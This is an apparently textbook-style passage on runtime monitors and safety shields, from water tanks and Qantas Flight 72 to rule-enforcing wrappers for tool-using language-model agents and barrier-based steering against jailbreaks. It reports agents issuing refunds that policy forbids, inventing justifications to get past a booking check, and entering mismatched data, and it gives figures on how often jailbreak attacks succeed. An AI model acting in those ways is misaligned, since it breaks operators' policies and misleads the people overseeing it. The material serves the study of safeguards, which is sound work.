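Ligatti and colleagues studied what a monitor could enforce if it could suppress a program's actions or insert new ones, as well as halt the program. They describe such monitors as *edit automata*.

One of their examples of suppression uses a rule that users must log in with authentication. An unauthenticated login followed by an authenticated one is acceptable, because it has the same effect as the authenticated login alone. A monitor that can only halt the program has no good response to an unauthenticated login. If it allows the login, the authenticated one may never follow. If it halts the program, it may cut off a user who was about to log in properly. A monitor that can suppress actions drops the unauthenticated login and waits for the authenticated one.

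Their example of insertion is the San Francisco cable car. A passenger must show a ticket to the driver or the conductor, either before or after boarding. If a passenger boards without showing one, the monitor inserts the action of showing the ticket to the driver. It does no harm if the passenger shows it again later, because showing a ticket twice counts the same as showing it once.

Both examples work because the rule treats certain edits as harmless. Ligatti and colleagues also consider a stricter standard, under which the monitor must pass on each action of a valid run unaltered before it examines the next. Under this standard, if the monitor knows nothing in advance about what the program might do, a monitor that can insert and suppress actions enforces exactly the safety properties, just like one that can only halt the program.

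Robots and vehicles are often closer to the strict standard, since a delayed braking command is not equivalent to a prompt one. A text decoder has more freedom if it holds the text back until it is finished, because it can then delete or rewrite words before anyone sees them. Monitors are also limited in what they can insert. For example, a monitor can't enter a password it doesn't have.

### Events that a monitor can see but not prevent

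Basin (2012) refines Schneider's account by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the passing of time. A rule that nobody may wait more than ten seconds for a shared printer is a safety property, because an eleven-second wait breaks it permanently. But Schneider shows that a monitor of his kind can't enforce such a rule, because time keeps passing after the monitor halts the program. The monitor could enforce a limit of ten program steps, because a halted program takes no more steps.

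The shield can also observe the outflow from the water tank but not prevent it. It can still keep the tank from running dry by opening the inflow valve early enough. Lookahead can make up for an uncontrollable event only if the system has some action that counteracts it.

### Low risk instead of no risk

Where no action is perfectly safe, a shield can apply a risk threshold, as in the earlier stairwell example. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues introduced these probabilistic shields in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018). Such a shield permits an action if the agent could then keep its risk over the next h steps at or below a threshold ε. According to the review, designers need the finite horizon h because even a very unlikely accident becomes almost certain if the system runs for long enough. They might set h to the length of the mission or the life of the battery.

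This guarantee is weaker than it looks. With an absolute shield, each permitted action leads to a state as safe as the last, so safety at every step adds up to safety overall. Small risks add up to a larger risk. The review illustrates this with an agent that repeatedly chooses between actions A and B, and a rule that the probability of disaster over four steps must not exceed 0.1. Suppose that A is harmless and that B leads to disaster 8% of the time. At each step the shield permits B, because the agent could take B once and then choose A from then on, for a total risk of 0.08. But an agent that takes B all four times has a total risk of

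1 − 0.92⁴ ≈ 0.28,

almost three times the limit, although the shield approved every action. The threshold limits the risk that the agent can still achieve, and the risk it actually runs depends on its policy.

A designer could instead track the risk the agent has already taken and forbid B after the agent has taken it once. The review describes this alternative as conservative and hard to compute, and it restricts the agent because of earlier risks even when nothing went wrong. Banning B entirely would work in this example, but in other environments the same approach would leave the agent with no actions.

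Pranger and Könighofer tested shields with two thresholds, 0.01 and 0.001, on an agent that had to cross slippery ground beside lava. On sloping tiles, the agent had a 10% chance of sliding north or south. It fell into the lava a few times during training with either shield, but kept falling in throughout training without one.

Accepting some risk can also improve performance. In an experiment in the review, a drone delivered packages among buildings, with a 5% chance at each step that the wind would push it off course. A shield with a threshold of zero sent it the long way around a building. Shields with thresholds of 0.03 and 0.05 let it fly between the buildings, slightly farther from the walls than it would otherwise have flown. The drone learned faster and earned more reward with these two shields than with the zero-threshold shield or no shield, though it had more collisions than with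 the zero-threshold shield.

Engineers can compute an absolute shield from a list of the places where the wind could push the drone, but for a probabilistic shield they also need the probability of each push. If they set the chance of a push at 5% and it is really 10%, an action that the shield rates at 0.03 could carry a risk of about 0.06.

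## When the written rule permits what nobody wanted

A mechanism that enforces its rule perfectly still lets through whatever the rule wrongly allows. Rules are too permissive for three main reasons. Some check an output's form but not its meaning. Some check each step separately when the harm comes from several steps together. Others leave out a fact that decides whether the output is acceptable.

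Suppose an online store has a language model handle returns. The model can call a refund tool, which takes an account number and an amount in dollars. The store wants customers to get back what it owes them. It also wants an employee to approve any refund that would bring one person's total for the month above $100. A customer has just returned a kettle that cost $50.

### Rules about form

The store's first rule is a schema that requires the amount to be a whole number. The model outputs a refund of 5,000, perhaps because another of the store's tools uses cents. Just as the booking form accepted 5,000 seats, the mask accepts this amount and would even accept −50.

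So the store adds a cap of $100 per refund. Now no single refund can exceed $100, whatever the model writes. But a $90 refund for the kettle still passes. Because the right amount depends on what the customer paid, any fixed cap low enough to block that refund would also block correct refunds for more expensive goods.

In their study of calls to online services, Maninger and colleagues used a test program that checks each call against the service's specification and separately compares it with a correct solution to the task. In one experiment, they combined the mask with a search program that added relevant documentation to the prompt. There were still no illegal calls, but several models produced a smaller share of correct calls than they had with neither aid. The documentation tended to make models fill in parameters that the task didn't need, and a call with an unnecessary parameter can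 be legal but wrong.

Even a complete grammar can miss some of a format's own rules, such as the rule against defining the same key twice in TOML, a format for configuration files.

The gap between form and meaning matters more when a computer will run the output. NVIDIA's *Improving Bash Generation in Small Language Models with Grammar-Constrained Decoding* describes grammars for Bash, a language for giving a computer commands. A program builds each grammar from a command's help text or a similar description. The grammar for grep, which searches files, allows up to eight options, then a search pattern, then up to five file paths. According to NVIDIA, this grammar "isn't intended to prove that every accepted command is safe".

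In one example, a small model had to read a list of filenames and delete those files. It had written the first half of the command, and its most likely next token was a line break, which would have left the command unfinished. The grammar mask removed the line break, and the model began to write xargs, the command that passes the filenames on for deletion. The user wanted those files deleted, but the mask would also have removed the line break if the list had named the wrong files.

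NVIDIA tested 13 small models on 299 command-line tasks. The average pass rate was 62.5% without the grammars and 75.2% with them. The weakest model, Qwen3-0.6B, improved from 16.7% to 59.2%, while Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct gained only one percentage point. This would be expected if the grammars mostly repair syntax, since better models make fewer syntax errors. A syntax checker also contributed to the improvement. It examined each command before it ran, and if it found an error, the model tried again with the error message and without the grammar, so some of the commands that ran were generated without the mask.

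Grammars built from help text are especially loose for broad commands. The one for curl, which transfers data over a network, may allow hundreds of options. NVIDIA suggests adding safety rules to such grammars, for example that curl may connect only to web addresses that use encryption, that every network command needs a time limit, and that certain destructive options are forbidden. These rules help in the same limited way as the cap on refunds. A rule requiring encryption, for instance, doesn't limit what curl sends or to whom.

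It also matters who writes the rule, since a constraint written by an untrusted party can itself steer the output.

### Rules about single steps

The store's $100 cap applies to each refund separately. If the refund tool is slow to reply and the agent retries whenever it gets no reply, the agent could issue ten $50 refunds for the same kettle, and each would pass.

The store responds with a running total. If r₁, …, rₙ are the refunds an account has already received this month, the monitor allows a new refund r only if

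r > 0 and r₁ + … + rₙ + r ≤ 100.

This guarantees that no account receives more than $100 in a month, as long as every refund goes through the monitor. The condition r > 0 is necessary because a "refund" of −100 would otherwise lower the total and allow later refunds to exceed the limit. The monitor doesn't need to look ahead, as with the earlier rule about confirming a customer's identity.

| Proposed refunds for a $50 kettle | Whole number | Cap of $100 per refund | Monthly total of $100 per account |
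|---|---|---|---|
| One of $5,000 | allowed | blocked | blocked |
| One of $90 | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| Ten of $50 to one account | allowed | allowed | only the first two allowed |
| Two of $50 to each of five accounts | allowed | allowed | allowed |

The running total still allows one duplicate refund for the kettle. A separate limit for each order would stop that, but the problem in the last row of the table is harder to fix.

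A monitor that enforces a running total has to store information about earlier calls. Between December 2025 and October 2026, three groups published systems that enforce rules over whole sequences of an agent's tool calls.

**Agent-C**, by Kamath and colleagues, is the system that makes a customer-service agent confirm a customer's identity first. Its rules specify which calls must come before or after others, and under what conditions. A condition can query the store's records or compare two calls, for example to require that the customer who identified herself also owns the order. To check a proposed call, Agent-C translates the rules and the record of calls into logical formulas, and a program called a solver determines whether the agent could still comply.

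If it couldn't, Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another. With open models, it can back up to the start of the call and continue from there. Commercial providers don't reveal the probabilities of all tokens, so with their models it has to request a whole new response. After a set number of failures, the model receives an error message instead.

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a set of 115 retail and 50 airline tasks in which a second language model plays the customer. They added 17 tasks to each group in which the customer wants something the policy forbids. In one of them, a customer who paid by credit card insists on a refund to PayPal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to issue that refund, although its instructions included the policy forbidding it. With Agent-C, the model refused and handed the case to a human.

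On the 17 retail tasks of this kind, Sonnet 4.5 kept to the policy 23.5% of the time without Agent-C and achieved the customer's harmful goal 29.4% of the time. With Agent-C, the figures were 100% and 0%. On ordinary retail tasks, its success rate rose from 76.5% to 80.5%.

The 100% compliance mostly confirms that the program works, because a theorem in the paper guarantees that every call Agent-C accepts complies with the written rules. The harm figure is better evidence that the rules were good, because the researchers listed the malicious actions for each task by hand. But there were only 17 tasks, and the same people wrote the tasks and the rules. Compliance also doesn't mean that the agent did its job. On ordinary airline tasks, Sonnet 4.5 with Agent-C succeeded only 43.5% of the time.

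**ContrAgent.** In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) write rules as contracts. Each contract contains an assumption about the agent's surroundings and a guarantee that the agent must keep if the assumption holds. For example, if the policy service supplies valid authorizations, the agent must keep refunds within the authorized limit. Both parts use temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". The operators connect simple tests, such as whether the agent has called a certain tool or a counter is below a limit.

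In the paper's refund example, the contract requires an approval, forbids refunds before it and limits refunds to $42. If the agent proposes a $50 refund after receiving approval, the monitor blocks the call. The contract language could also limit the running total of refunds, because the monitor can count cumulative amounts.

After every call, ContrAgent reduces each rule to what the agent still has to satisfy, instead of rereading the whole conversation. It reports a violation when nothing could satisfy the remainder. It never reports a violation falsely, but it can detect an unavoidable one later than an exact check would. By default, ContrAgent blocks the offending call and gives the agent the reason, for instance that it must check the policy first. A contract can instead redirect the agent to a safer call or refer the case to a human. Some duties, such as sending a confirmation after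 each refund, have no deadline, so ContrAgent reminds the agent of them at the end of the session and records a failure if the agent still doesn't act.

To show why sequences matter, Xiao and colleagues constructed four violations in which each call would be acceptable by itself. In one, the agent makes more than the two transfers the rule allows. A filter that checks only one call at a time cannot catch any of these violations, but ContrAgent caught all four.

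They also ran a larger test on SOPBench, which covers seven areas of customer service, including banking and healthcare. The written procedure permits some of the tasks and forbids others. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, the averages were:

| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second model judging each call | 24% | 98% |
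| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

With a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, putting the procedure in the prompt blocked only 45% of the forbidden tasks. ContrAgent still blocked 98%, but the weaker agent completed fewer of the permitted tasks (68%).

In MENTOR, Anand and colleagues start from a company's manual in ordinary language. One language model translates the manual into temporal logic and limits on call arguments. A second model writes test cases from the manual and labels each as compliant or not. A program compares these labels with the results of applying the formal rules, and a third model helps settle disagreements. The researchers acknowledge that final agreement is evidence, not proof, that the rules match the manual. Translating such manuals is difficult for human experts too.

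When MENTOR blocks a call, it quotes the relevant sentence of the manual and suggests either a permitted alternative or the same call with corrected arguments. If the model's token probabilities are available, MENTOR can also mask tokens that lead only to forbidden calls and raise the probability of tokens that lead to useful ones. It masks each argument separately, so two arguments that are fine individually can still form a forbidden combination. MENTOR therefore checks the finished call again before it runs.

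The main results count a task as solved only if the agent succeeds in all five attempts. On tasks adapted from a successor to τ-bench, GPT-5.4 mini improved from 21% to 40% in retail and from 34% to 61% in airline. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved less in retail, from 23% to 26%. On banking tasks from the benchmark that Xiao and colleagues used, the small model Llama 3.1 improved from 0% to 76%.

These scores are not comparable with Agent-C's 100% compliance, because they require the agent to finish the task correctly five times in a row. MENTOR does not allow an agent to stop while it has unfinished duties, but in the tests on retail and airline tasks, it let the agent stop after 25 calls even if duties remained.

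### Facts the rule leaves out

The store keeps a separate running total for each account, so a customer with five accounts can collect $500 in a month without any one account's record looking wrong.

This can easily happen with rules like MENTOR's, which track each trip separately so that checking the distance from Toronto to Chicago doesn't entitle an agent to book a flight from Toronto to Montreal. If the store tracked each account separately, it would count one person with five accounts as five customers.

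To repair the rule, the store has to tell the monitor which accounts belong to the same person. The monitor can then guarantee that no group of linked accounts receives more than $100 in refunds in a month without approval. It still can't stop refunds to accounts that the store has failed to link, and it has no information on whether the customer returned the kettle.

A rule may also check the right kind of fact too loosely. For the PayPal case, Agent-C looks up how the customer paid, which the conversation may not mention. The store's policy allows refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card in the customer's account. Kamath and colleagues print a condition that accepts the original method or any payment method whose name contains "gift_card". This condition would accept someone else's gift card unless another rule or the refund tool checks the owner.

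Sometimes the agent itself supplies the fact that a rule depends on. Kamath and colleagues gave their agents an extra tool for recording that the customer has confirmed an action. A rule that requires this record guarantees that the agent has reported a confirmation, but not that the customer gave one.

Agents do make up such facts. In one task that Anand and colleagues describe, the manual allows business class on short flights only for an urgent business need. When the booking tool rejected a request for lack of an urgent need, agents without a shield often invented one. MENTOR instead extracts the reason from the customer's request before the agent's first call, so an invented reason doesn't help. But it uses another language model to read the request, and that model can misread it.

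Rules can also be missing. For one benchmark, ContrAgent's library contains 37 rules that the monitor can check from the names, arguments and order of calls, but it omits those that need facts from a database. Xiao and colleagues also replayed 5,435 recorded unsafe runs by 23 models from SOPBench, and their contracts caught 75.1% of them. Perfect information about whether the agent's main action had succeeded, the fact that most affected the monitor's verdicts, raised detection only to 75.4%. They therefore attribute the remaining quarter to violations that no contract covered. For 19 of the 23 models, the contracts wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of safe runs, so most errors in the replay were missed violations.

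For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the agent in the live test, the contracts caught only 54.7% of the recorded unsafe runs. The 98% from the live test measures something different and is probably a poor guide to the share of all violations that ContrAgent would catch.

The programs that score benchmarks can have the same fault as the rules they test. Anand and colleagues examined a benchmark in which an agent looks up details such as a patient's insurance status and uses them to register the patient. The scoring program ignored what the agent entered, and the simulated registration tool returned the correct answer regardless. Of the runs counted as successes, 68% of Qwen3's and 48% of Llama 3.1's contained entries that didn't match the lookups.

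### What the logs don't record

A rule can only use facts that reach the monitor. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) studied how much a monitor could catch from the logs that existing benchmarks provide. Without running any agents, they replayed recorded runs through MonPoly, which checks logs against rules in temporal logic.

They wrote five general rules. Each requires an earlier approval for one kind of risky action: destroying data, switching off protections, spending money, sending information out, or changing the settings of a device or system. In symbols, the rule for destructive actions is

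for every action a: destructive(a) → approved(a) at some earlier point.

The rules flagged 71.8% of 483 recorded attacks in STAC, a benchmark in which harm builds up over a chain of tool calls. In AgentDojo, which tests agents against hostile instructions hidden in the data they read, the rules flagged 70.1% of the 1,931 attacks that had succeeded against GPT-4o. But they also flagged 29.3% of 123 ordinary runs. In the banking tasks, where most legitimate work involves payments, they flagged 79.2% of ordinary runs.

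The false alarms arose because the AgentDojo logs contain no approvals. Without them, a rule against unapproved payments flags every payment, legitimate or not. Kekatos and colleagues point out that a simple keyword list would have produced the same verdicts.

They got better results with a revised payment rule that used a fact the logs did contain, flagging only transfers to payees who had never appeared in the account's records. In banking, the revision reduced false alarms from 44.0% to 24.0% of ordinary runs, but it also reduced detection from 79.2% to 70.0%. These false-alarm rates come from only 25 runs, but across 700 ordinary banking runs by various models, the revised rule removed 75 false alarms and added none. The rule works only if an attacker can't tamper with the records it relies on.

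The study's monitor also had a small permissive error. It recognized approvals by keywords, including "ack", presumably short for "acknowledge". Those letters also appear in the names of unrelated tools for the messaging service Slack, so the monitor could count a call to one of those tools as an approval. After the researchers corrected this and a similar error, detection in AgentDojo rose from 61.6% to 70.1%.

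Some rules could not be tested because AgentDojo, STAC and a third benchmark in the study, R-Judge, did not record the time of each action or the state of the system before and after it. For example, a rule that consent must be less than 24 hours old can't be checked without timestamps. Kekatos and colleagues wrote their own logs to show that MonPoly could enforce such a rule. It accepted a data export 12 hours after consent and flagged one after 48 hours. This shows that the language can express the rule, but not how well the rule would work in practice.

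They propose that future benchmarks record 12 fields for every action, including the time, the object, any approval, and the state before and after. AgentDojo would still have no approvals to record, because its user sends a single message and the agent then works alone. In τ-bench, where the customer keeps talking to the agent, 52.5% of 1,980 recorded runs contained explicit permission before the agent changed any data. The store's rule about refunds above $100 likewise needs an employee the agent can ask and a place to record the answer.

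## When the world model, the sensor or the learned boundary is wrong

Even when a rule matches what people want, the mechanism that enforces it can compute the wrong permitted set if its model of the world or its sensors are wrong. Some newer filters for language models add a third source of error, a boundary between safe and unsafe that a neural network learned from examples. An error in any of these can let a forbidden outcome through or block a safe one.

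### A wrong model of the water tank

The water-tank shield lets the agent open the valve at 93 liters, on the assumption that at most 2 liters flow in each second. Suppose a plumber fits a wider inlet pipe, and 3 liters a second now flow in. The safety rule is still right, but nobody updates the shield. The agent opens the valve at 93 while nobody is drawing water:

| Seconds since opening | Highest level in the model | Actual level |
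|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93 | 93 |
| 1 | 95 | 96 |
| 2 | 97 | 99 |
| 3 | 99 | 102 |

The tank overflows even though the shield works as designed. The level after one second already shows that the model is wrong, but by then the agent can't close the valve without breaking the three-second rule.

The error can also stay hidden, because the gauge shows only the net change in level. If someone draws 1 liter a second while 3 flow in, the level rises by 2 liters a second, which the model allows. The tank might run like this for months, then overflow the first time the valve opens near 93 liters with all the taps closed.

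The usual remedy is to use a model that covers a range of possible behavior. Alshiekh and colleagues require the model to be conservative, meaning it must allow everything the real environment can do. It may also allow things that never happen, so designers need only upper and lower limits on the inflow, not its exact value. Hobbs and colleagues suggest the same for runtime assurance, where engineers can use a nondeterministic model, which predicts a range of next states wide enough to include the real one.

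If q is the largest inflow that the model allows, in liters a second, the highest level at which the agent may open the valve is

99 − 3q.

This gives 93 liters for an inflow of 2, 90 for an inflow of 3 and 69 for an inflow of 10. If the real inflow never exceeds 2, a shield built for 10 prevents the agent from opening the valve between 70 and 93 liters with no gain in safety.

If the model allows an inflow of 33 liters a second, no shield exists. Even if the tank held a single liter, three seconds of inflow could fill it to 100, so the agent would eventually have to risk either an overflow or a dry tank. Extending the range downward rules out a shield after a smaller change, because allowing for a water supply failure means including zero inflow while the valve is open. The tank can then run dry whatever the agent does. Designers therefore have to leave some possible events out of the model,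 and the guarantee doesn't cover them.

Caution slows the car driving toward a wall. If a wet road can halve the braking force, the monitor has to enforce the lower speed limit for half-force braking on dry days too. If the monitor measured how wet the road was, it could relax the limit in good weather, but then it would depend on a sensor.

### Qantas Flight 72

Designers can treat a small sensor error much like uncertainty about the inflow. If the gauge on the water tank may be wrong by up to 2 liters, the shield can forbid opening the valve at any reading above 91. But this only works if the designers know how large the error can be.

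On October 7, 2008, Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330 carrying 315 people from Singapore to Perth, suddenly pitched nose-down while cruising at 37,000 feet. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), attributes the dive to computers responding to a danger that didn't exist.

The supposed danger was a stall, in which a wing loses lift because its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the oncoming air, is too large. The A330 has three primary flight control computers, one of which is in control at any time. If the angle of attack exceeds a threshold, that computer lowers the nose, whatever the pilots are doing. In this arrangement the pilots are the policy, and the computer is a runtime monitor enforcing a good rule, that the aircraft must not stall.

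Three units supply the computers with the angle of attack and other measurements. About two minutes before the dive, unit 1 began to send brief, wildly wrong values, or spikes. Its processor was probably labelling the value of one measurement as another, and investigators never found out what triggered this. The other two units worked normally throughout the flight.

The designers had expected occasional bad data, and the computers handled it as follows:

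1. Normally, they used the average of units 1 and 2.
2. They compared all three units with the middle value. If unit 1 or 2 was too far from it, they used the last good average for 1.2 seconds.
3. If a unit stayed too far from the middle value for more than one second, they rejected it for the rest of the flight.
4. When the 1.2 seconds were over, they accepted the next readings from units 1 and 2 without making the comparison in step 2.

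This procedure dealt with almost all of the spikes on Flight 72. It failed when two spikes came 1.2 seconds apart. The true angle was about 2.3 degrees. The first spike made the computers hold that value, and it ended too soon for them to reject the unit. A second spike, of 50.6 degrees, was present at the moment when the 1.2 seconds ran out. The computers averaged it with the correct reading from unit 2:

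(50.6 + 2.3) / 2 ≈ 26 degrees.

Two protection functions responded to this value. High angle-of-attack protection, which prevents stalls, commanded 4 degrees of movement from the elevators, the tail surfaces that raise and lower the nose. Anti pitch-up compensation, which counters the nose's tendency to rise at high speed and high angles of attack, commanded another 6. The computer added these together, and the total of 10 degrees was close to the most that the two functions could command.

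For about 1.8 seconds, the pilots' controls had no effect on the aircraft's pitch. The ATSB's interim report, *In-flight upset* (2009), includes the captain's account that he pulled back on his sidestick and it seemed to do nothing at first. In effect, the set of permitted commands excluded the right one, which was to keep flying level.

The aircraft descended 690 feet, throwing almost everyone who wasn't strapped in against the ceiling. More than 60 passengers had been sitting with their seat belts unfastened. The dive injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew members, 12 of them seriously.

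A larger error would have done less harm, because an average above 30 degrees would have made the computers switch to a mode without high angle-of-attack protection, leaving only the 6 degrees from the other function.

The aircraft had plenty of redundancy, but little of it helped. Each computer had two channels that checked each other, and different teams had written the software for each channel. This protects against programming mistakes, but both teams worked from the same specification, so both channels contained the same flaw. After the spike, the channels disagreed slightly because they read the sensors at slightly different moments, and control passed to another computer, which ran the same procedure on the same data. Less than three minutes after the first dive, the aircraft pitched down again, though less sharply.

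The flaw came from an attempt to fix a different sensor problem. The original procedure, which Airbus had taken from its A320, had no 1.2-second memory. During a test flight in December 1991, units 2 and 3, whose sensors sit close together on the right side of the fuselage, were both briefly wrong, and the computers rejected unit 1, which was correct. Airbus redesigned the procedure, and the new version had the weakness that caused the accident.

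The company's safety assessment had listed this outcome, a pitch-down command that the crew could not counteract. But it identified only one possible cause, two units failing together, and put the probability of that at less than one in a billion per flight hour. The assessment drew on the suppliers' analyses of how their units could fail, and the analysis for this unit didn't include repeated spikes.

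The accident is the only known case in over 28 million flight hours on the A330 and its sister model, the A340. The ATSB found that this rate, less than 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, was within the range that the certification guidance accepted for an event of this severity. Airbus had set a stricter target of one per billion flight hours. If the true rate had met that target, the chance of even one such accident in 28 million hours would have been about 3%, so the real risk was probably higher than the assessment suggested.

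Other limits on the monitor made the flaw less dangerous. Below 500 feet, high angle-of-attack protection acted only after the angle had been too high for two seconds, and by then the computers would have rejected a faulty unit. Anti pitch-up compensation worked only at high speed. The investigators therefore thought it very unlikely that the flaw could have caused the loss of the aircraft.

Airbus first told crews to switch off any unit that showed the same kind of fault. It then removed the 1.2-second memory from the software. The new version still averages units 1 and 2, but it checks their consistency in more ways and rejects a unit for the rest of the flight if its readings oscillate. The ATSB notes that simple additions to the old design, such as a check on whether a reading was plausible, would have prevented the accident or reduced its effect. But each addition makes a system more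 complex, so designers include one only when they have identified a need, and in this case they hadn't identified one.

### Control barrier functions

In the water tank and A330 cases, people at least knew where the boundary was. Nobody can write down a similar boundary for harmful text, so some researchers have trained neural networks to learn one. They then use a control barrier function, a tool from control engineering, to keep a language model's output within that boundary.

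A barrier function b assigns a number to every state x of a system. The number is zero or more inside the safe set and negative outside it. It is a *control* barrier function if, in every safe state, at least one available command u satisfies

rate of change of b(x) under u ≥ −α · b(x),

where α is a positive constant. (The general definition allows other increasing functions of b in place of α · b.) The condition lets b shrink, but only in proportion to how much of it is left. At the boundary, where b is zero, it may not shrink at all. A system that starts in the safe set and always obeys the condition therefore stays there.

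For the car, a suitable function is the highest safe speed minus the actual speed:

b = √(2d) − v.

If the car accelerates at a, this quantity changes at a rate of −v/√(2d) − a. With α set to 1, a filter based on the condition gives these limits two meters from the wall:

| Speed | b | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| 2.0 | 0 | −1 (full braking) |

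The filter gradually restricts commands as the car approaches the speed limit, whereas a simpler monitor would allow any command until the last moment. A larger α makes the filter intervene later.

The proof takes b as given. If b is positive in a dangerous state, the filter can keep the system there without breaking the condition.

### Steering a language model with a learned barrier

*Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to language models with a method called BarrierSteer. Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, that later layers use to compute the probabilities of the next token. The hidden state changes with every token, so we can treat it as a point moving through space, like the position of a car.

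To learn the boundary, the researchers use prompts and responses that people or automated classifiers have labeled safe or unsafe. They run the model on these and record its hidden state at every token of the response. They then train a small neural network, b, to output positive values for safe states and negative values for unsafe ones. Each label applies to a whole response, so every token of an unsafe response counts as unsafe, including a harmless opening such as "Here is".

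While the model is writing, BarrierSteer looks at how the hidden state has changed since the previous token. If this change d breaks the barrier condition, BarrierSteer replaces it with the closest change u that satisfies it. For a single barrier, this is

u = d + k · ∇b, where k = max(0, −α·b − ∇b·d) / ‖∇b‖².

Here ∇b is the direction in which b increases fastest. If d already satisfies the condition, k is zero and nothing changes. This is the smallest-correction filter from runtime assurance, applied to a model's internal numbers. When there are several barriers, such as one for violence and one for privacy, BarrierSteer merges them into one function that is never larger than the smallest of them. Keeping the merged function at or above zero therefore satisfies every barrier.

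Tran and colleagues prove that each correction satisfies the merged barrier condition, so steering keeps a hidden state inside the learned safe set, or pushes it back toward it if it is outside. The result assumes that the hidden state moves in roughly a straight line over one step. The push can also be weak. With α at 0.01, the value used in the main experiments, an unsafe state only has to recover 1% of its remaining shortfall with each token. At that pace, more than a third would remain after 100 tokens.

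BarrierSteer changes the hidden states from which later layers compute token probabilities but removes no tokens, so it is not an output mask in the strict sense. Its theorem covers the hidden states, and Tran and colleagues acknowledge that the method gives no worst-case guarantee for the text the model writes. They also acknowledge that even the guarantee for hidden states is useful only if the learned barriers capture the intended meaning of safety.

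In one of their experiments, they trained 14 neural-network barriers for the small model Qwen2-1.5B, one for each category of harm, and merged them. Harmful responses fell from 22.8% to 0.9%. With simple linear boundaries trained on the same data, the rate was 2.9%. The theorem also applies to linear boundaries, so the threefold difference presumably comes from how well each kind of boundary separates safe states from unsafe ones.

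The main tests used four models and two kinds of attack. In the first, the researchers used nine known methods for tricking a model into a harmful answer. The same methods had produced the training data, but the harmful requests were new. The second was an adaptive attack, which adjusts its prompts to the defended model and played no part in the training. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded:

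| Model | Known attacks: undefended | Known attacks: BarrierSteer | Adaptive attack: undefended | Adaptive attack: BarrierSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% | 0.0% | 70% | 53% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% | 0.8% | 74% | 20% |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1% | 1.3% | 72% | 2% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% | 0.7% | 62% | 25% |

In tests on Gemma, BarrierSteer stopped every known attack, but the adaptive attack still succeeded more than half the time, with large differences between runs.

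Stronger steering blocks more attacks but has side effects. On Qwen2-1.5B, raising the steering strength α from 0.01 to 0.3 reduced the adaptive attack's success rate from 25% to about 1%. But the model then refused 70% of the harmless prompts in a test of excessive caution, up from 29%. Even at the lower setting, it scored 13% on a school mathematics test, compared with 25% without steering. The other three models lost little or nothing on that test.

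An automated classifier decided which responses counted as harmful. If the classifier and the training labels miss the same kinds of harm, the tests would not reveal them. The four models are also small by current standards, and Tran and colleagues leave larger ones to future work.

### Adding a safety margin

A system that obeys an ordinary barrier condition may stay very close to the boundary, where a slight error in b can make the difference between safe and unsafe. *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) proposes a filter that keeps the system at least a chosen margin away from the boundary. The filter uses a barrier Lyapunov function, a penalty that grows without limit as the system approaches the edge of that margin.

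Let h be the highest permitted toxicity score minus the current score, and let ε be the margin. One of their penalties is

V(h) = log(h / (h − ε)).

With a margin of ε = 0.1, the penalty is about 0.4 when h is 0.3, 1.1 when h is 0.15 and 2.4 when h is 0.11. It becomes infinite at 0.1. The filter drives the penalty down toward its value at a comfortable distance, set at h = 0.3 in the experiments. Because the penalty stays finite, h can't reach the margin. Singh and colleagues prove that h never falls below the smaller of its starting value and the comfortable distance.

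A margin can absorb some error in a learned boundary. The filter needs a smooth scoring function, so engineers may have to replace the real classifier with a smooth approximation. If the two scores never differ by more than 0.04, a margin of 0.1 on the approximation leaves at least 0.06 on the original. But this protects only against measured disagreement between the two classifiers. If both give a harmful text a score near zero, it appears to be as far from the boundary as possible, and no margin will catch it.

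The proof also concerns an idealized language model, in which a continuous flow replaces the separate layers and the filter can push on the representation of the first token at every instant with unlimited force. The proof doesn't account for rounding or the random choice of tokens. It holds only while the system stays in a region where engineers have verified that the filter's push has an effect.

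The experiment was smaller still, with no text and a model of just two tokens, each a point on a circle. A simple formula, rather than a learned classifier, scored toxicity by how far the second token pointed from a fixed safe direction. Over 150 trials, the new filter's median closest approach to the toxicity threshold was 0.34, compared with 0.08 for an ordinary barrier filter, but it used about 56 times as much control effort.

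No trial crossed the threshold, but 1.3% entered the margin, which the theorem rules out. Singh and colleagues think this probably happened because the program updates the filter at intervals, while the proof assumes continuous updates. The braking car had the same problem when its monitor checked only every half second. In a harder test, where an adversary disturbed the filter's commands, 18% of trials crossed the threshold, compared with 55% for the ordinary filter. Singh and colleagues make no claim about the safety of deployed language models.

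### Which mechanisms are exposed to which errors

The mechanisms in these examples differ in what they have to know:

| Mechanism | Current state | Next state | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask for a text format | the text, held in memory | the same text plus one token | a written grammar |
| Water-tank shield | a gauge | a model of the inflow and outflow | written limits |
| A330 protections | three measuring units | no forecast, only a reaction to the measured angle | a threshold set by engineers |
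| BarrierSteer | the hidden state, held in memory | a straight-line approximation | a network trained on labeled responses |

A mask for a plain text format is largely unaffected by errors in a world model or sensor. The decoder stores every token the language model has written, so it doesn't need a sensor to determine the current text. It also doesn't need to predict how the world will respond. If the text so far is an opening bracket and the next token is "true", the result is always an opening bracket followed by "true".

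A mask can still allow unusable text, because another program usually has to read the output. For example, a mask built for a newer version of a format may allow text that an older program rejects. The protection is also weaker when a rule depends on something outside the text. The store's refund monitor has to look up how a customer paid, so an incorrect payment record can cause a wrong decision, just as a broken gauge can for a shield.

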